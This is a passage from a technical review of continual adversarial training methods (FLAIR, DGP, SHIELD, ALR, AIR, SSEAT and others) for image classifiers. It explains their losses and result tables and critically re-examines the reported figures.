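On Split-CIFAR-10, FLAIR had about a third of the gradient and Hessian forgetting of plain adversarial training. Its flatness term produced only part of this reduction. Without it, separated logits and distillation lowered gradient forgetting from 1.641 to 0.964. On Split-CIFAR-100, these two components produced about 95% of the reduction.

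Both measures record any change, so a network that became flatter around old images would also score above zero. The early version's measurements are better evidence that flatness disappears, because they show the gradients growing.

### Matching the response to an attack

Computing Hessians during training would take too long, so FLAIR compares outputs instead. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a Taylor expansion around the clean image gives

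$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta .$$

Subtracting the clean output leaves only the terms that contain the gradient and the curvature:

$$\Delta f=f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta .$$

FLAIR computes this difference for the current model $f_t$ and for the saved model from before the task, $f_{t-1}$, using the same image and the same perturbation. It then penalises the distance between the two differences. If $D$ is the absolute difference, the penalty for one old class is approximately

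$$\Big|\big(\nabla f_t-\nabla f_{t-1}\big)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\big(H_t-H_{t-1}\big)\delta\Big| ,$$

which is zero if the gradient and the curvature have not changed. Cho and colleagues call this flatness-preserving distillation. In practice they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$.

Suppose the old model gives a stored aeroplane image an aeroplane logit of 2.0, which an attack lowers to 1.7. The current model gives 1.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. Distillation on the clean image measures only the 0.2 drop from 2.0 to 1.8. The flatness penalty measures how differently the two models respond to the attack. The attack changes the old model's logit by −0.3 and the current model's by −1.6, a difference of 1.3.

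The full loss during task $t$ is

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{new}},\,y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{BCE}\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{old}},\,f_{t-1}(x')\big)+\beta\,D\big([\Delta f_t]_{\text{old}},\,\Delta f_{t-1}\big),$$

where $x'=x+\delta$ is the perturbed image and BCE is the separate yes-or-no loss for each class. The BCE on the new outputs teaches the new classes. The term with weight $\alpha$ makes the old outputs match the previous model's outputs on the perturbed image, and the term with weight $\beta$ preserves the response to the attack. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 2. With 2,000 stored images on Split-CIFAR-10, the results varied little for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 and $\beta$ between 1 and 2.

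The early version argues that minimising the difference drives the changes in gradient and Hessian to zero, but this does not follow from the equation. For each old class, the penalty compares one number, so it constrains the logit's 3,072-component gradient only along $\delta$. A change in the gradient can also cancel a change in the curvature. However, PGD computes new perturbations throughout training, so the penalty covers several directions, including those where the current model is weakest.

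Without a replay memory, the training images also show only new classes. FLAIR then preserves how the aeroplane logit behaves around photographs of cats and birds, and flatness around aeroplanes can survive only if this effect carries over to aeroplane images. The lower gradient forgetting on old test images suggests that the effect partly carries over.

The early version paired the flatness term with logit adjustment distillation, whereas the published method uses separated logits. The earlier form compared the old model's internal features for a clean image and its perturbed version, and multiplied each feature by $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the squared change in that feature and $\beta$ is a separate setting. Features that reacted strongly to the attack therefore counted for less in distillation. Cho and colleagues intended this to reduce the old model's overconfidence on classes it had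 never seen, and report that it helped the network learn new tasks.

### What each part contributes

Cho and colleagues tested the parts of FLAIR on Split-CIFAR-10 without stored images. The last column is calculated from their robust accuracy and robust backward transfer (R-BWT):

| Parts used | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | R-BWT | Average PGD accuracy just after each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
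| Separated loss, no distillation | 22.55% | 11.07% | 9.23% | −53.34 | 53.7% |
| Separated loss and distillation | 40.24% | 16.60% | 15.84% | −28.41 | 39.3% |
| Flatness term | 41.16% | 17.57% | 16.24% | −31.21 | 42.5% |
| Separated loss, distillation and flatness term (FLAIR) | 43.64% | 18.42% | 17.02% | −22.09 | 36.1% |
| Augmentation | 19.02% | 16.42% | 16.38% | −72.00 | 74.0% |
| Augmentation, separated loss and distillation | 40.23% | 20.10% | 18.07% | −33.79 | 47.1% |
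| Augmentation and flatness term | 43.92% | 21.94% | 19.66% | −25.21 | 42.1% |
| All parts (FLAIR+) | 44.22% | 22.42% | 20.46% | −24.66 | 42.1% |

Adding the flatness term to the separated loss and distillation raised clean accuracy by 3.40 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.18 points. It reduced robust forgetting by 6.32 points, but the network learned each new task slightly less robustly. The AutoAttack gain is small but probably real, since all four of FLAIR's repeated runs scored above 15.84%, the accuracy of the version without the flatness term.

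The flatness term did nearly as well without output distillation as with it. The table marks the whole separated-logit component as absent in the row without distillation, but the new classes probably still had their separate loss. Ordinary cross-entropy over all classes would push the old logits down, and a penalty on differences would not prevent this. For example, if an aeroplane's logits fell from 2.0 and 1.7 to −5.0 and −5.3, the response would still be −0.3 and the penalty would be zero. The model would then retain only the last pair of classes, and its clean accuracy would be at most 20%, well below the reported 41.16%.

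If so, the right comparison is between 22.55% and 41.16%. The flatness term almost doubled clean accuracy even though it does not fix the level of any old output. A likely reason is that the network can reproduce the old model's responses only if it keeps the features that produced them. Those features also help it recognise clean images.

With augmentation, adding the flatness term to distillation raised clean accuracy by 3.99 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.39 points. Adding distillation to the flatness term raised them by only 0.30 and 0.80 points, respectively. The two components therefore provide much of the same benefit, with the flatness term contributing slightly more. This ablation has no replay memory, so their relative contributions may differ when stored images already help preserve the old outputs.

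### Whether flatness explains the robustness

Cho and colleagues hypothesize that flatness forgetting and lost robustness are linked, but their comparison of methods only partly supports this. R-LwF-MC had much lower gradient forgetting than plain adversarial training and also lost less robustness on old tasks. EWC had higher gradient forgetting than plain adversarial training but a better R-BWT (−58.98 versus −72.36), partly because it had less robustness to lose. FLAIR+ had slightly lower gradient forgetting than FLAIR but a worse R-BWT.

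Forgetting can also cause the loss of flatness. With only two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(1-p_y)\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}}-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Suppose the network gives the correct class of an aeroplane image a probability of 95% just after learning it and 5% at the end of the sequence. The factor $1-p_y$ rises from 0.05 to 0.95, so the loss gradient grows nineteenfold even if the slope of each logit stays the same. Rising loss gradients on old images therefore partly reflect the fact that the network now misclassifies them.

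This affects the early measurements, which used the loss, and possibly the later ones. The formulas for GF and HF use the model's output, but the surrounding text describes flatness of the loss. ResNet-18's logits are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Since the HF values are large, Cho and colleagues probably used the loss there too. Measuring the gradients of the logits instead, and only on old images that the network still classifies correctly, would remove this effect.

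The ablation is stronger evidence because it shows the effect of changing the training. Adding the flatness term lowered gradient forgetting from 0.964 to 0.582 and improved robust accuracy. But the term distils the old model's behaviour under attack, so it could reduce forgetting in general and increase flatness only as a by-product. Clean accuracy improved more than robust accuracy, which fits this explanation. A fair control would replace the flatness term with an equally strong distillation term on clean images and compare flatness and robustness.

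Flatness alone is also not enough for robustness. A network can preserve its gradients perfectly around an image on which it was never robust. On Split-CIFAR-10, FLAIR and FLAIR+ had almost the same gradient forgetting (0.582 and 0.557), but FLAIR+ was 3.44 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

### Fixing outputs and gradients through the weights

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao et al., 2024) preserves flatness by restricting how the weights can change. Its method, double gradient projection (DGP), extends gradient projection memory (GPM), which keeps old outputs fixed. DGP also tries not to change the gradients of those outputs with respect to the input image.

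For example, suppose a layer has three inputs, and every old image gives it inputs of the form $(a,b,0)$. Changing the weights on the third input does not affect the layer's output for old images, because those weights multiply zero. GPM therefore lets a new task change them freely. Now suppose a small perturbation of an aeroplane image moves the third input from 0 to 0.1. If training on birds and cats has made the weights on that input large, the perturbation changes the layer's output a lot, even though the output for the clean image is the same as before. DGP also forbids changes to the weights on the third input, which in this small example leaves the layer unable to learn anything new.

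For a full layer $l$, let $X^l$ be the inputs it receives from old images, $X$ the images themselves and $\Delta W^l$ the change in its weights. GPM imposes only the condition on the left, and DGP imposes both:

$$X^l\,\Delta W^l=0,\qquad \frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l=0 .$$

If every layer meets both conditions exactly, the old outputs and their input gradients stay the same. Real layers receive varied inputs, so exact equality would leave no room for learning. DGP approximates it as follows:

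1. The network trains on a task with a defence that makes its input gradients small.
2. The method passes a sample of the task's images through the network and records the inputs to each layer. For Split-CIFAR-100 the sample holds 100 images.
3. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a matrix, picks out the main directions in these inputs. DGP stores them as base vectors.
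4. DGP does the same for the gradients of the layer inputs with respect to the pixels.
5. During the next task, DGP removes the part of each weight update that lies along the stored directions. With the base vectors as the columns of $P$, the update becomes $\Delta W-PP^\top\Delta W$.

On Split-CIFAR-100, Ru and colleagues kept enough directions to cover 97% of the squared size of the layer-input matrix, and raised this share by 0.3 percentage points with each task. For gradients, they used 99.6%.

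DGP preserves steep gradients as faithfully as shallow ones, so it needs a defence that makes them shallow in the first place. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, Ru and colleagues used input gradient regularisation, which trains with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}\| .$$

They also tried adversarial training on handwritten digits, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. DGP's advantage over the other methods was larger with this training than with gradient regularisation.

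### A weaker constraint and its storage cost

The full matrix of gradients is too large to decompose quickly, because each CIFAR image contributes 3,072 rows. Ru and colleagues therefore add the gradients over all pixels, which leaves one row per image. They call the result a weak guarantee.

The sum shows how a layer's inputs respond if every pixel value rises by the same amount, but PGD raises some values and lowers others. If two pixels have gradients of 5 and −5, the sum is zero, and it is still zero if the gradients grow to 50 and −50. An attacker can then do ten times as much damage even though the constraint is still met.

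Ru and colleagues checked the effect by measuring the cosine similarity between the input gradients of the first task's images before and after training on later tasks. The similarity declined relatively slowly under DGP. However, cosine similarity compares only directions. Gradients that grew tenfold without changing direction would still have a similarity of 1, so the measurement does not show that the network stayed flat.

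DGP stores no images, but its base vectors take up space. The widest constrained layer in the CIFAR-100 network has 2,048 inputs, so its basis can hold up to 2,048 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, about as many numbers as the layer has weights. At four bytes per number, a full basis takes as much space as roughly 5,500 uncompressed CIFAR images, more than the replay memories hold in most of the experiments on FLAIR and ER.

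This storage does not keep growing with the number of tasks. Once the vectors span all the directions in a layer, no further updates are possible, so DGP compresses them and discards the least important directions, which weakens the protection of old knowledge. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that a growing set of base vectors may also limit learning even before it spans all the directions.

### Results with separate heads

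In the Split-CIFAR-100 experiment, each of the ten tasks has its own first layer and its own output layer (head), so the model needs the task label. Its accuracies are therefore task-incremental results. Ru and colleagues used an AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and averaged their results over five runs.

They used a perturbation limit of 2/255 for AutoAttack and 4/255 for PGD and FGSM. They chose these low limits because at stronger settings every method, including DGP, lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks. All the methods below use input gradient regularisation:

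| Method | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | Column labelled FGSM, 4/255 | Column labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 10.3% | 12.8% | 46.5% | 19.4% |
| EWC | 12.6% | 23.2% | 56.8% | 30.5% |
| GEM, with stored images | 21.2% | 19.4% | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| GPM | 34.4% | 36.6% | 58.2% | 53.7% |
| DGP | 36.6% | 39.2% | 67.2% | 48.0% |

The last two columns are almost certainly swapped, because as printed, every method is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, by 27 points for ordinary gradient descent. The order of the columns determines whether DGP lowers clean accuracy. As printed, DGP is 5.7 points below GPM on clean images, which Ru and colleagues attribute to its tighter constraints. With the columns exchanged, it is 9.0 points above GPM. The table alone can't confirm the swap, and the accompanying text agrees with the labels as printed.

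Under AutoAttack, DGP's lead over GPM is only 2.2 points. GPM alone preserved much more robustness than the other baselines, so holding the outputs fixed accounts for most of the benefit on CIFAR-100.

The results on handwritten digits give better evidence for the gradient constraint. In Permuted MNIST, each of ten tasks shuffles the pixels of the digits in a different fixed order. GPM and DGP had clean accuracies of 97.2% and 97.6%, but their accuracies under AutoAttack were 70.4% and 81.6%. In Rotated MNIST, where each task rotates the digits by a different angle, GPM and DGP had clean accuracies of 97.1% and 98.1%, and AutoAttack accuracies of 68.8% and 81.6%. Since clean accuracy hardly differed, less forgetting overall is unlikely to explain DGP's gain in robustness.

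DGP also stores more base vectors than GPM, so its weights change less overall. A version of GPM with the same number of vectors would show whether the gradient directions matter or whether any extra restriction would help.

Ru and colleagues also suggest that existing defences conflict with existing continual learning methods. For example, they argue that the penalties added by EWC and gradient regularisation pull the weights in different directions. They say many learners performed almost like ordinary gradient descent, but on Permuted MNIST, EWC had 84.9% clean accuracy and ordinary gradient descent had 36.8%. The table also lacks runs without the defence, so it doesn't show how much the defence lowered each learner's clean accuracy.

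### Generating a separate network for each task

If the weights for an old task never change, the network's outputs and gradients around that task's images cannot change either. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use this fact by giving every task its own weights. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates them. Its input is a short list of trainable numbers that identifies the task, called the task embedding. With $\Phi$ for the hypernetwork's parameters and $e_t$ for the embedding of task $t$, the classifier's weights are

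$$\theta_t=\mathcal H(e_t;\Phi).$$

Learning a new task changes $\Phi$ and could therefore change the weights generated for old tasks. SHIELD penalises this directly. Before task $t$ it keeps a copy $\Phi^*$ of the hypernetwork, and during training it adds

$$L_{\text{out}}=\frac1{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big\|\mathcal H(e_s;\Phi^*)-\mathcal H(e_s;\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

This penalty requires no old images. At test time the model needs the task label to choose the right embedding.

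For robustness, SHIELD uses interval bound propagation, which passes the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network instead of searching for one harmful perturbation. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the activation function have midpoints $W\mu+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$.

For example, if $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the output range of a neuron that computes $2x_1-x_2$ has a midpoint of 0.8 and a half-width of 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives a lower bound $\underline z_i$ and an upper bound $\overline z_i$ for every logit.

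SHIELD then trains on the worst combination, which uses the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. It blends this loss with the ordinary one:

$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z,y),$$

where $\hat z$ is the worst combination. Training begins with $\kappa=1$ and single images, then widens the ranges and lowers $\kappa$ to 0.5 by the halfway point. The total loss is $L_{\text{IBP}}$ plus a weighted $L_{\text{out}}$.

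The bounds are safe but can be very loose. If two neurons output the same value $x$ and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and returns a range twice as wide as the range of $x$. Such errors accumulate over the layers, so the training loss can penalise wrong answers that no attack could produce.

Krukowski and colleagues add Interval MixUp, which blends the midpoints of the ranges around two images and limits the width of the blended range near decision boundaries. The loss for each image's label is weighted by that image's share of the blend.

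### What SHIELD guarantees

Interval bounds can prove that a prediction is robust. If

$$\underline z_y>\max_{j\ne y}\overline z_j ,$$

no perturbation within the limit can change the predicted class. This holds against every possible attack, unlike a result from PGD or AutoAttack. The guarantee applies to one image and one set of weights, and someone has to compute the bounds to know whether it holds.

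Krukowski and colleagues extend the claim to the training images of all tasks seen so far, but only if training successfully minimises both the interval loss and the penalty on changed weights. Training may fail to do this, and even if the claim holds for training images, it may not hold for test images. Reporting the share of test images from each old task that meets the inequality at the end of the sequence would give a stronger result. That share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound.

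### SHIELD on Split-CIFAR-100

The supplement to *SHIELD* gives results for a version without Interval MixUp, trained with a limit of 2/255. It has 5.6 million trainable parameters, about as many as DGP's network, which has 5.5 million. Its clean accuracy was 59.36% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 54.55%, compared with 36.6% for DGP. This version therefore kept 92% of its correct answers under AutoAttack. The clean result averages five runs and the AutoAttack result two.

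The supplement lists DGP's clean accuracy as 67.2%, swapping the two suspect columns from Ru and colleagues without comment. If the swap is correct, SHIELD's clean accuracy is 7.8 points lower than DGP's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 18.0 points higher. The supplement attributes the lower clean accuracy to a small classifier and to training against stronger perturbations.

SHIELD's accuracy was 54.53% under PGD with 100 steps but only 47.71% under single-step FGSM, although PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM at the same limit. Either the PGD test used a smaller limit, or the network's gradients are unreliable for an attack that follows them for many steps, which would be a sign of gradient masking. Rotated MNIST shows the same pattern, with 92.76% under PGD and 82.21% under FGSM. AutoAttack is the more reliable test, but on Split-CIFAR-100 it used only half of FGSM's limit.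 The best available estimate of SHIELD's accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most 47.71%, about the same as the 48.0% that the supplement gives for DGP under FGSM.

The supplement also lacks a comparison with ten separately trained classifiers, which would forget nothing and could be used here because the model is given the task identity. The hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 50 units. If each unit connects to every weight the hypernetwork generates, SHIELD's 5.6 million parameters allow at most about 112,000 weights per classifier. Ten separate classifiers of that size would need about 1.1 million parameters, a fifth of SHIELD's total. A hypernetwork could still be worthwhile for much longer task sequences, or if sharing parameters helped the model use old tasks to learn new ones. Comparing SHIELD with ten classifiers trained separately with the same interval loss would show whether sharing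 helps.

### Perturbed embeddings in a language model

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* reports that a method called AdvCL improves both standard performance and robustness. The method trains Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on six text tasks in turn and perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. Some perturbations raise the loss, while others move the text's representation towards the average representation of the previous task. A further penalty keeps representations from clustering too tightly around the current task's average. Average performance without an attack rose from 55.21 to 56.64, and forgetting fell from 3.42 to 1.50 points. These results do not settle whether an image classifier can avoid losing clean accuracy. The language model starts with extensive pretraining and updates only a small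 set of added parameters, so it forgets little even without AdvCL, while adversarially trained ER with 200 stored images forgot about 80 points on Split-CIFAR-10. AdvCL also limits the total length of a perturbation in embedding space, which is not directly comparable to a limit of 8/255 on every pixel. Joint training on all six tasks without perturbations reached only 52.92, less than learning them in sequence, so it cannot serve as an upper reference here as it does for CIFAR. The gain of 1.43 points is also uncertain, because each task has only 200 test examples, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 points.

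## When the attacks change and the classes do not

"Continual adversarial training" can also mean training a model on a fixed set of classes while new kinds of attack appear one after another. The model has to become robust to each new attack without losing clean accuracy or robustness to earlier attacks. The defender usually still has the original training images, so it can recreate any earlier attack on any class.

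### Four attacks on the same images

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against four attacks in turn:

- The $\ell_2$ attack limits the total length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2\le0.5$, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
- StAdv moves pixels to slightly different positions, which bends the image.
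- The $\ell_\infty$ attack is the usual one, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value.
- ReColor shifts the colours of the image.

Robustness to one of these attacks does not guarantee robustness to the next. For example, a change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 pixel values has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit.

The network trains for 100 epochs against the first attack and for ten more each time a new attack appears. The simplest form of this fine-tuning uses only the newest attack. A second form, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, replays old attacks. It picks one known attack for each batch, favouring those that currently cause the most errors.

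Dai and colleagues judge a defence by its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every known attack. Their formal goal allows a higher loss for a short period after a new attack appears, so the speed of the update matters too.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Let $h(x)$ be the logits for image $x$, and let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the sets of images that two attacks can make from it. The furthest that attack $k$ can move the logits is

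$$d_k(x)=\max_{z\in C_k(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2 .$$

$\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ are the average losses under the two attacks, with $\mathcal L_1$ the larger. For $n$ independently drawn images, Dai and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\rho$

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

$M_1$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the logits, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. The last term covers sampling error and shrinks as $n$ grows. In the rest of the proof, the difference between the losses on two attacked images is at most $M_1$ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits.

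The bound is loose. For cross-entropy, $M_1$ is $\sqrt2$. If one attack moves the logits by 0.5 on average and the other by 1.5, the bound allows a gap of 2.83 even without sampling error, which is more than the total loss of a model that guesses evenly among ten classes (2.30). The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce, namely how far an attack can move the logits.

Their regulariser, adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation (ALR), adds this distance to the training loss:

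$$\mathcal L+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m d(x_i) .$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images, $d$ is the distance for the attack in use, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. ALR is similar to the TRADES penalty but uses the Euclidean distance between logits instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To save time, it searches for the worst perturbed image with a single gradient step.

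The theorem limits the gap between one model's losses under two attacks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended the theory to forgetting, which compares an earlier and a later model under the same attack. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is robust, since it can do equally badly under both attacks. They prove that the same expression limits the gap between clean loss and loss under the worse of the two attacks, but that gap can shrink because clean loss rises.

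### Results on CIFAR-10

The last column gives union accuracy over the attacks known at that stage:

| Attacks so far | Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Adversarial training | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 69.70% |
| $\ell_2$ | With ALR | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 69.84% |
| $\ell_2$, StAdv | Newest attack only | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 41.05% |
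| $\ell_2$, StAdv | Newest attack only, with ALR | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% | 55.04% |
| All four | Newest attack only | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| All four | Newest attack only, with ALR | 90.45% | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.20% |
| All four | Replay of old attacks | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| All four | Replay of old attacks, with ALR | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

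ALR lowered clean accuracy by 1.74 points in the first stage. When the network then trained on StAdv alone, clean accuracy fell by 2.19 points with ALR and 10.28 without it. Accuracy under the old $\ell_2$ attack fell by 7.62 points with ALR and 24.25 without it.

Without replay, the network ended with about 90% clean accuracy but had lost almost all its robustness to StAdv. Replay prevented much of this loss but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. Adding ALR to replay raised union accuracy by 5.48 points and clean accuracy by about one.

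Nearly all of that final gain comes from StAdv and ReColor. ALR changed the final accuracy under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks by less than one point. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, but only a single 20-step attack each for StAdv and ReColor, so a stronger search might find more adversarial images and reduce the gain. However, in the first stage ALR also raised AutoAttack accuracy from 28.41% to 34.00% under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which the network had not trained against, and this is some evidence that the benefit is real.

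The order of the attacks mattered more than the regulariser. When the sequence began with $\ell_\infty$ and ended with $\ell_2$, replay without ALR reached 37.23% union accuracy and 85.11% clean accuracy. Adding ALR raised union accuracy to 38.24% and lowered clean accuracy to 84.56%.

Training from scratch on all four attacks, using the worst one for each image, gave 37.44% union accuracy and 84.30% clean accuracy in about 61 hours. The regularised sequence that began with $\ell_2$ took about 27 hours, with union accuracy 2.5 points lower and clean accuracy 3.3 points higher.

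Dai and colleagues also tested ALR only during fine-tuning, on 144 pairs of attacks and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It raised union accuracy for most pairs but lowered clean accuracy. The better clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table may therefore depend on using ALR from the first stage. Random noise was a substitute that took less compute in initial training, but during fine-tuning it often lowered union accuracy.

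### Results on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Dai and colleagues found that ALR generally did not improve on fine-tuning without it. These are the results after all four attacks, with replay and ten epochs of fine-tuning per attack:

| First attack | ALR | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | No | 64.82% | 41.09% | 19.78% | 16.55% | 32.26% | 10.57% |
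| $\ell_2$ | Yes | 64.11% | 42.52% | 10.89% | 21.36% | 34.05% | 8.11% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | No | 62.44% | 36.77% | 26.06% | 20.96% | 35.91% | 15.83% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Yes | 57.56% | 37.55% | 22.52% | 24.64% | 35.77% | 15.96% |

ALR improved robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ attack in both orders and reduced robustness to StAdv. In the second order, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.88 points and left union accuracy almost unchanged.

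ALR looks slightly better in the earlier stages. It raised union accuracy over the known attacks in five of the six fine-tuning stages across the two sequences, by 0.1 to 2.6 points, but lowered clean accuracy in all six, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve on this dataset. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks reached 18.74% union accuracy and 59.12% clean accuracy, so fine-tuning fell well short of what the network could learn.

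### Replay without stored images

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, assume that the defender no longer has the data from earlier attacks. Their method, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), makes substitutes for that data from the current adversarial images. Isotropic replay adds random noise to an image and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it, which breaks up the pattern of the current attack. Anisotropic replay blends two images, giving the first a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. For both kinds of image, a distillation loss pulls the new model's outputs towards those of the previous model. Another loss term pulls the new model's outputs for the current adversarial image and its noisy copy towards each other.

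Zhou and Hua treat clean images as a task of their own, which the model can learn first or last. The other two tasks are the single-step attack FGSM and ten-step PGD:

| Dataset and order of tasks | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: clean, FGSM, PGD | Adversarial training | 70.93% | 40.70% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10: clean, FGSM, PGD | AIR | 75.75% | 53.51% | 43.12% |
| CIFAR-10: PGD, FGSM, clean | Adversarial training | 84.59% | 36.80% | 21.87% |
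| CIFAR-10: PGD, FGSM, clean | AIR | 76.66% | 52.44% | 42.35% |
| CIFAR-10: all at once | Joint training | 70.62% | 51.35% | 44.36% |
| CIFAR-100: clean, FGSM, PGD | Adversarial training | 42.01% | 22.30% | 17.80% |
| CIFAR-100: clean, FGSM, PGD | AIR | 47.08% | 27.34% | 23.04% |
| CIFAR-100: PGD, FGSM, clean | Adversarial training | 47.04% | 22.62% | 19.50% |
| CIFAR-100: PGD, FGSM, clean | AIR | 44.16% | 27.04% | 23.12% |
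| CIFAR-100: all at once | Joint training | 45.33% | 30.23% | 21.25% |

AIR raised clean accuracy by about 5 points when clean images came first, but lowered it when they came last (by 7.93 points on CIFAR-10). On CIFAR-10, it protected accuracy on the older tasks in both orders but reduced it somewhat on the newest, and its final accuracies were similar whichever task came first. On CIFAR-100 with clean images first, it improved the newest task as well, raising PGD accuracy by about 5 points.

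Zhou and Hua point out that AIR sometimes beats joint training, but this joint run is a weak baseline. In Wang and Ding's comparison, TRADES on the same WideResNet-34-10 did far better, with about 85% clean accuracy and 53% under the stronger AutoAttack. Zhou and Hua left AutoAttack out because it is an evaluation tool with no matching training procedure, but they could still have used it to test the finished models.

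FGSM and PGD search the same set of permitted images, so a model that is robust to PGD should also withstand FGSM. The fall in PGD accuracy after training on FGSM probably reflects overfitting to a single-step attack. StAdv and ReColor allow different kinds of change to an image, so they better test whether a model can learn to resist new attacks.

### Stored adversarial images and few-shot training

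Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, store a limited number of images instead. Their method, SSEAT, trains first on clean images and then on one type of attack per stage. To choose which images to replay, it makes several copies of each one, altered by changing the colours, slanting the image or removing a patch, and checks whether the model gives them all the same label. If eight of ten copies get the same label, the image's uncertainty is 0.2.

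SSEAT treats images with low uncertainty as typical of their class and images with high uncertainty as close to a decision boundary, and it is meant to store both. Mi and colleagues keep boundary images out of their memory. The difference may be reasonable, because a few odd images distort an old class less when the model still sees other images of that class.

To preserve clean accuracy, SSEAT distils knowledge from the previous stage's model. The first model is trained only on clean images, so SSEAT resembles ARREST, which also draws on a normally trained network. But each later model in SSEAT learns from its immediate predecessor, so small losses of clean accuracy could add up over many stages. The researchers report that SSEAT achieves better clean accuracy and robustness than competing methods.

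Both SSEAT and AIR assume plenty of adversarial images at every stage. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the SSEAT researchers, drops that assumption and trains on only a few examples of each new attack. One loss pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries, and another balances the updates across attacks. For replay, the method fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the features of past adversarial images and draws artificial features from it. The researchers report higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Artificial features take little space, but they could become outdated if training changes the layers that produce the real ones.

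### A separate defence model

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network to handle adversarial images. This defence model first trains on a large set of images from one attack, such as PGD. For each later attack it receives only a few labelled examples per class.

The method turns every new attack into a new set of classes. On CIFAR-10, the defence model starts with ten outputs and gains ten more per attack. If "cat" is output 3, a cat under the first new attack is output 13, and under the second it is output 23. The remainder after division by ten is the predicted class, so all three count as "cat". Training changes only the newly added outputs and keeps the feature extractor fixed. To preserve the old decision boundaries, the method stores one average feature vector, rather than images, for each class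 under each attack.

A third, small network sets the weight given to the original classifier and the defence model for each image. Clean accuracy can stay high because the original classifier was never adversarially trained and still handles most clean images. In the reported experiments, the system keeps high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The attacker in these tests knows the original classifier's architecture and training data but does not know about the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could compute perturbations against the whole system, including the network that sets the weights. The results therefore do not show that a separate model can defend against white-box attacks, which were used to test the other methods in this section, without the usual loss of clean accuracy.

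### Mistakes that an update introduces

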